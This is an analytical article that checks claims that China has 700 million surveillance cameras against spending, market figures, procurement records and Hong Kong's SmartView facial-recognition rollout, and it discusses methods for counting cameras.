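Comparitech adds that the 700 million cameras "form the SkyNet project". Skynet is a police programme that had 20 million cameras in 2017, according to state television. To reach 700 million by 2025, the police would have had to add 85 million a year, about two thirds of the professional cameras that IHS Markit expected manufacturers to ship worldwide in 2018. Private cameras would add to the police total, so the figure for China would have to be far above 700 million.

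Public spending offers another check on the figure of 700 million. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) reports analysts' estimate that Chinese authorities spent 300 billion yuan on the hardware and installation of the first generation of surveillance equipment in the mid-2010s. Divided among 700 million cameras, this would be about 430 yuan ($63) each, including installation. A recent tender from Yaodu in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with analysis software, or more than 5,100 yuan each.

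At Yaodu's price, 300 billion yuan would buy 58 million cameras. Newer models with AI can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and at a third of Yaodu's price the same money would buy about 175 million. This estimate is rough because it relies on one tender and leaves out what the authorities bought later, but it makes a network of 700 million police cameras very hard to believe.

Earlier reports had also confused Skynet's camera count with the national total. CSET describes Skynet as one of several overlapping government projects and puts the number of public and private cameras in China at more than 200 million. The 2022 Voice of America report, as Chinascope summarised it, attributed more than 200 million to Skynet alone. In 2024, The Debrief's *600 Million Camera Skynet to Spy on Lunar Activity* attributed to Skynet the top of a range for the whole country. SecurityInfoWatch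 made a different mistake, reporting Comparitech's figure as more than 700 million public cameras worldwide.

The share of cameras controlled by the state is uncertain. Asia Society's *Do China's Surveillance Systems Cross the Line?* gives an estimate from about 2010 that only 30 percent were purely under government control, although the owners of many others, such as internet cafes, had to share their footage with the security forces. Most of the construction under Skynet and Sharp Eyes came later, so the share could well have changed.

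### How Comparitech's totals came back as city data

In April 2026, camera counts for individual Chinese cities spread on the social network X, and Radio Free Asia reported on them. According to Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State*, a summary of that report, an X user had compiled totals of 15.06 million cameras for Shanghai and 11.16 million for Beijing. These are Comparitech's figures of 15,065,778 and 11,168,320, expressed in millions and truncated to two decimal places.

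Comparitech calculated these figures from the national total of over 700 million that appeared beside them. They were bound to agree with that total, so they were not separate evidence for it, although they looked like it.

The number of people per camera also varied between cities, as one would expect of real local data, whereas Comparitech's method gives every city one camera for about every 2.02 people. The table shows the population that each ratio implies.

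| City | Cameras | People per camera, as reported in 2026 | Population this implies | Population at Comparitech's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 15.06 million | 1.6 | 24 million | 30.5 million |
| Beijing | 11.16 million | 2 | 22 million | 22.6 million |
| Guangzhou | 7.35 million | 2.5 | 18 million | 14.9 million |
| Chongqing | 8.98 million | 3.5 | 31 million | 18.2 million |

Someone evidently divided Comparitech's camera totals by population figures different from the ones Comparitech used. Chongqing is the clearest case. The municipality has more than 30 million people, many of them in small towns and the countryside, but Comparitech calculated the number of cameras from a much smaller population. Chongqing therefore seems to have less than half of Shanghai's camera density only because the two calculations used different boundaries.

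Even on these figures, none of the four cities has as many cameras as residents, although Chinascope states in its subtitle that cameras outnumber people in major cities.

The report's interviews are better evidence, but of who installs cameras rather than how many there are. A Shanghai man whom the authorities monitor said that three or four cameras pointed at his home and that they belonged to the city police, the district police and the local community management. This is one man's account, but it shows how several agencies can each add cameras in the same place.

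### What the market figures show

ABI Research estimated that there were 765 million cameras worldwide in 2022. If China had 700 million of them, the rest of the world would have had 65 million, fewer than IHS Markit had estimated for the United States alone in 2018. ABI Research's *Video Surveillance Camera Installed Base* (2023) drew on the firm's earlier data and interviews with manufacturers and service providers.

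Comparitech's current edition is from 2025, so it is fairer to compare its figure with an estimate for that year. ABI Research expected growth of 6 percent a year, which would bring the world total to about 910 million in 2025. If 700 million of those cameras were in China, about 210 million would be elsewhere. ABI also forecast 148 million cameras in North America and 128 million in Europe by 2030. If the totals for these regions grew at the same rate as the world total, they would have had about 206 million cameras between them in 2025, leaving only a few million for India, Japan, Latin America, Africa and everywhere else.

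So 700 million doesn't fit ABI Research's figures in either year. But ABI Research's world total is well below IHS Markit's, which weakens this objection to the 700 million figure. ABI Research may use a narrower definition or assume that cameras wear out sooner, in which case its estimate for China would be lower too.

People often take sales figures since 2021 as a sign that China's camera network has stopped growing. Omdia reports that the Chinese market for video surveillance equipment shrank by 9.6 percent in 2024, its third annual fall in a row. Subtracting the $16.8 billion spent outside China from the world total of $25.9 billion leaves about $9.1 billion for China, 30 percent below the 2021 peak of roughly $13 billion. Omdia blames the property slump, tight public budgets and weak business confidence. Another research firm, Novaira Insights, found a further fall of 4.0 percent in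 2025, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Novaira* (2026).

The number of installed cameras can grow while revenue falls. It grows as long as makers ship more cameras than owners retire, even if shipments are falling. Revenue also depends on price. If the average price and revenue both fall by 10 percent, makers have sold as many cameras as before.

A total of 700 million by the end of 2025 is therefore possible in principle. Starting from IHS Markit's 567 million for 2021, China would have had to add about 33 million cameras a year, less than half the pace the firm had forecast for the three years to 2021. But if cameras last four years, owners would also have had to replace all 567 million by then, so China would have needed to buy 175 million a year. At that rate, its 2024 spending works out to only $52 per camera, including recorders and other equipment. In 2018 it spent $70 to $105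 per camera on the cameras alone.

A longer service life would make 700 million much more plausible. A person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that most of the current generation of cameras dated from the mid-2010s and needed upgrading after years of weather damage. That suggests a life of around ten years, at least for cameras that local authorities own. Based on IHS Markit's shipment figures for 2018, each extra year of service life adds roughly 65 to 100 million cameras to the Chinese total. Two extra years could account for the whole difference between 567 and 700 million, if shops and offices kept their cameras longer too. The figure of 700 million could therefore be about right by luck, even though nobody has shown where it came from.

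The number of cameras is also getting harder to estimate from spending. Olcott reports that some authorities keep their old cameras and add AI functions by replacing only the servers between the cameras and the central data centres. SecurityWorldMarket describes a similar shift in the Chinese market from new projects to upgrades and replacements. Novaira expected revenue in China to grow again in 2026, partly because a worldwide shortage of memory chips and hard drives was pushing up prices. A rise in revenue that year may therefore be as poor a guide to the number of cameras as the earlier falls were.

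IHS Markit's former analysts have updated their installed base estimates since 2019, but the results are not public. Philippou published Omdia's third report on the subject in December 2022. According to its abstract, the report covers network, analogue and HD CCTV cameras worldwide. The abstract gives no totals, and only subscribers can read the rest of the report.

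## 2017 to 2026: camera counts in studies of AI-enabled policing

Writers often treat the number of cameras in China as a measure of how many faces the state can recognise. In 2017 the state broadcaster CGTN called all 20 million Skynet cameras "AI-equipped". An October 2025 NDTV headline, *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition*, does the same for one city. Hong Kong's police want 60,000 cameras in their network by 2028, but they have since said that they lack the computing power to match faces on every camera.

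A camera can identify a passer-by only under four conditions. It has to be on a network, which a camera that records to a box under a shop counter is not. The police need access to that network. The picture must show the face sharply and from a usable angle. Finally, software has to compare the face with a database that includes the person. If *N* is the installed base and each *p* is the share of the remaining cameras that meet the next condition, the number of working facial-recognition cameras is

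$$F = N \times p_{\text{network}} \times p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{image}} \times p_{\text{software}}$$

Nobody knows these shares for China, so a national camera total gives only an upper limit on *F*. With IHS Markit's figure of 567 million cameras, *F* is about 35 million if each of the four shares is one half, and about 232 million if each is 80 percent.

There is no known national count of facial-recognition cameras in China, and it would be hard to decide what to include in one. ChinaFile found that the cameras local authorities most often buy are ordinary networked ones of 2 to 4 megapixels. A count of only cameras sold for facial recognition would miss any ordinary cameras that feed matching software, and would include cameras whose owners never use the function. In Britain, Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reports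 that North Tyneside and Preston each run more than 100 facial-recognition cameras, while some other councils have bought cameras with the function built in but have not used it yet.

### What local governments buy

Purchasing records are better evidence of what the state wants its cameras to do. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to mid-May 2020. Chinese authorities publish these notices so that companies can bid, and many have long annexes that list the equipment and explain its purpose. The phrase "human face" appeared in only one of the notices announcing a winning bidder in 2009, but in about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment.

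The notices also show how officials define coverage. Officials in Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, wanted "30 percent coverage" of its key public spaces, which they defined as 30 cameras per square kilometre, or about 9,900 across the town's 330.6 square kilometres. Full coverage would have needed 100 per square kilometre, or more than 33,000 cameras. ChinaFile compares these figures with Chicago, which had 30,000 government-run cameras in 2018, or 50 per square kilometre. The network Shishan put out to tender would have been 60 percent as dense as Chicago's, and full coverage would have been twice as dense. Officials elsewhere define full coverage differently, so a Chinese town's claim of "100 percent" coverage cannot be converted into a number of cameras.

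Xiqiao, a neighbouring town of roughly 300,000 people, made at least six purchases between 2006 and 2019 to install at least 1,400 cameras, including 300 facial-recognition cameras from 2019. That is about 4.7 cameras per 1,000 people, one of them for facial recognition. Comparitech's ratio for every Chinese city, 494 per 1,000, is about a hundred times as high.

Most of that gap comes from cameras that a town's notices leave out. The notices don't cover private cameras, and they may not cover those that the county, the city or the transport authorities bought. Even as a count of police cameras, 4.7 per 1,000 people looks too low, because Skynet's 20 million cameras came to about 14 per 1,000 nationwide in 2017 and ChinaFile places Xiqiao at the leading edge of surveillance practice in China. Either other agencies own many of the cameras there or the Skynet figure is inflated. The notices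 can also overstate the number, because officials do not always install what they buy, and some cameras from 2006 have surely stopped working.

The notices are too incomplete to be added up into a national camera count. Those from 2016 to 2020 that mention Sharp Eyes led to purchases of more than 14 billion yuan, less than 5 percent of the 300 billion yuan that analysts told Olcott the authorities had spent on their first generation of equipment. The two figures cover different programmes and years, so the share of spending missing from the notices could be well under 95 percent.

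The share of cameras with facial recognition varies too much between places to be used to estimate missing counts. Facial-recognition cameras made up about a fifth of Xiqiao's planned total. When Chongxin, a county in Gansu province, sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, its notice listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

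Chongxin's choice of sites also suggests that a few hundred cameras at doors and ticket gates may identify more people than several thousand on open streets. Xiqiao's planners ranked public places by how easily a camera could get a clear view of each face. They ranked security checkpoints highest, because people pass through them one at a time, and pavements and scenic areas near the bottom. A tourist climbing the local mountain would pass at least nine places where the police could capture an image of their face, and a tenth at the summit, beside a statue of the goddess Guanyin.

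### Protest, informers and software

Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of records in *AI-tocracy* to study whether facial recognition helps the government keep control. They combined about three million Chinese government contracts with news-based data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the months after unrest in their area.

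Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because places that expect unrest buy more. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police bought earlier. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in prefectures that had already invested in the technology. The economists also found that companies that won such contracts later developed more software for both commercial customers and the state.

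The weather test is a clever way around the problem, but it relies on news reports of unrest. If the prefectures that bought the most surveillance also censored the most, some unrest there could have gone unreported. The study measures contracts, so its results would be the same whether China had 300 million cameras or 700 million.

The political scientist Minxin Pei doubts that technology is the main reason China's surveillance system works. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei argues that the Communist Party's control depends on its organisation of police officers, local officials and informers, who by Pei's estimate make up around 1 percent of the population. Much of this organisation existed before the cameras, and it can monitor known critics without them.

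Grid management, which divides a town into small units and assigns workers to watch each one, requires a lot of labour. A former mayor of Guangzhou, quoted by ChinaFile, said that a worker responsible for 200 families could know every family member within six months. Street cameras cannot show who has fallen out with the local government or is planning a petition.

The reply to Pei is that AI reduces the need for these people. Software can search a month of footage for one face, which would take officers weeks, and can raise an alert when a known person arrives at a station. *AI-tocracy* partly supports this, since the technology seems to reduce unrest beyond what local officials and informers already achieve. But the paper doesn't show that any town managed with fewer informers.

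In the Hong Kong Legislative Council paper *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), the city's Security Bureau and police estimate that expanding their camera network will save HK$19.7 million of officers' time a year from 2028–29. Running costs that year will be about HK$85 million. They say they cannot cut any posts because the hours saved are spread across officers who also do other work. The estimate covers police who search footage but not informers, so it addresses only part of the argument, but it gives little sign that software is replacing people.

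The number of cameras cannot settle this dispute, because its effect on staffing depends on the software. Without automatic analysis, the state needs more staff to watch the footage as it adds cameras. Automatic analysis may reduce the staff needed for the same number of cameras.

### Hong Kong: new software on existing cameras

Hong Kong's police began putting up cameras in April 2024 under a programme called SmartView. By July 2025 many of the new cameras had facial recognition, but the police had not switched it on. Eric Leung, a senior superintendent, told the public broadcaster RTHK that the police would do so "when our backend is ready" (*Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs*, 2025). They hoped to switch it on by the end of 2025.

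On 16 November 2026, police activated facial recognition across a network of more than 10,000 cameras, according to *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026). This required no new cameras, so it did not change the camera count.

*Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), by the anoni.net community, uses local press reports to describe two kinds of police work affected by the change. Officers can search stored footage for a suspect's face or have the system watch for a person and alert them. In an October trial, police found a care-home resident in their eighties within 90 minutes of the missing-person report.

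According to the same press reports, the network is far from matching every face all the time. An officer ranked inspector or above has to approve each use of facial recognition. Because computing power is limited, the police direct it to particular cameras when they need round-the-clock analysis. The police keep footage for about a month but may keep facial-recognition data for up to 180 days, so they can still look up where a person they searched for appeared after the footage is gone. These limits don't depend on the number of cameras, and the police could relax any of them without buying more.

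Camera counts differ even for Hong Kong, which has detailed official papers. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, gives more than 5,000 cameras installed since 2024, half of Zhao's figure. The Security Bureau's paper probably explains the difference, since it reports that by the end of 2025 the police had installed about 5,000 cameras of their own and connected about 6,000 that belonged to other departments and organisations.

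The same distinction matters for the target of 60,000 cameras in 2028. The Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po, in *逾萬支鏡頭升級 銳眼明天起能認人* (2026), reports that the police plan to have installed at least 15,000 by the end of 2027. If they meet both targets, most of the remaining 45,000 will probably be existing cameras that they connect to their network, for example in public housing estates, at the airport and in shopping malls. Four malls have already agreed. The police network could then grow several times over while the number of cameras in Hong Kong rises much less.

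TVB News' *Security Bureau expects 6mn surveillance cameras will be installed by 2028* (2026) reported a target of 6 million cameras in both its headline and text. Another version of the story has the same headline but gives 60,000 in the text, which the bureau's paper confirms. Somebody probably misread 6 *wan* as 6 million. *Wan* is a Chinese unit meaning ten thousand, so 6 *wan* is 60,000.

Checking the figure against the budget would have revealed the mistake. The bureau asked for HK$4.07 billion to set up the second and third phases. That would be less than HK$700 per camera for 6 million cameras, including fibre-optic lines and software. Only 22 percent of the money is for hardware, which includes servers and storage as well as cameras, and 32 percent is for network connections.

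The table uses rounded populations to compare SmartView with other networks. The figure for Singapore comes from the Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView*, a public information page.

| Network | Cameras | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| SmartView, end of 2025 | about 11,000 | 1.5 |
| Xiqiao, planned purchases to 2019 | at least 1,400 | 4.7 |
| SmartView, target for 2028 | about 60,000 | 8 |
| Chicago, government-run, 2018 | 30,000 | 11 |
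| Skynet, 2017 | 20 million | 14 |
| Singapore police | about 90,000 | 15 |
| Comparitech's ratio for Chinese cities (includes private cameras) | 700 million nationwide | 494 |

Hong Kong's police can now search for faces across their network with about a third as many cameras per resident as Xiqiao had planned.

The number of cases SmartView was credited with helping to solve also grew much faster than the network's reported size. The police reported 899 such cases up to January 2026 and 2,192 up to the end of October. The monthly average rose from roughly 41 to 144, and nearly all of that rise came before the network began using facial recognition. The police may have installed or connected more cameras during the year, and officers may have got used to checking the system. Some of the cases might also have been solved without the cameras.

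### Counting from a register and from the street

The Chinese government may now be collecting the data for a better count. A regulation in force since 1 April 2025 requires the managers of many video and image systems to register them with the police. It covers systems that collect, transmit, display and store images related to public security. China Law & Practice's *State Council, Regulations for the Administration of Video and Image Information Systems* (2025) specifies that these are systems in public spaces. The State Council presented the regulation's 34 articles mainly as a privacy measure, and they ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms, student dormitories and changing rooms.

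The camera systems that must be registered under the Beijing police's notice include those on main roads, bridges and squares, in shopping centres, schools, hospitals, parks and public car parks, at airports and stations, on buses and underground trains, and at motorway service areas. Managers have 30 days to register a new system, and had until 1 July 2025 to register one already in use. They can register on a website run by the Ministry of Public Security, which suggests that the ministry could compile national figures.

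Such a register would separate cameras in public places from the rest, which no sales-based estimate can do. It would still not count every camera, because the list does not include homes, factories or ordinary offices, and some managers will fail to register. Managers also register systems rather than individual cameras. One system may have a few cameras or thousands, so a total requires each entry to state the number. The ministry is not known to have published any totals.

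Researchers outside the government could instead sample photographs of streets. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, did this for ten large American cities and six others around the world. They took 1.6 million images from Google Street View at randomly chosen points, had a computer vision model look for cameras, and then had people check everything the model found. The checks remove false alarms but not the cameras that the model missed, so the researchers also estimated its recall, the share of visible cameras that it detects. In simplified form, their estimate of density is

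$$d = \frac{n}{r \times \ell}$$

where *n* is the number of confirmed cameras, *r* is the recall and *ℓ* is the length of road that the images cover. If people confirm 120 cameras along 400 kilometres of road and the model finds 60 percent of those visible, the density is 0.5 per kilometre. The real results ranged from 0.2 in Los Angeles to 0.9 in Seoul.

The researchers used the same method in every city, so their counts, unlike Comparitech's, can be compared between cities. The method requires no assumptions about sales or how long cameras last. However, it finds only cameras visible from the road, so it misses those inside shops, stations and courtyards, as well as any installed after the photographs were taken.

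Google Street View does not cover mainland China, so a study there would have to use images from Chinese map companies such as Baidu. It would also need a new estimate of recall, the share of cameras the model detects, because a model trained on foreign streets might miss Chinese cameras, especially where several are mounted on one pole. A photograph rarely shows who owns a camera or where its footage is sent. In Hong Kong, building owners decide whether to post a notice that their cameras feed the police network.
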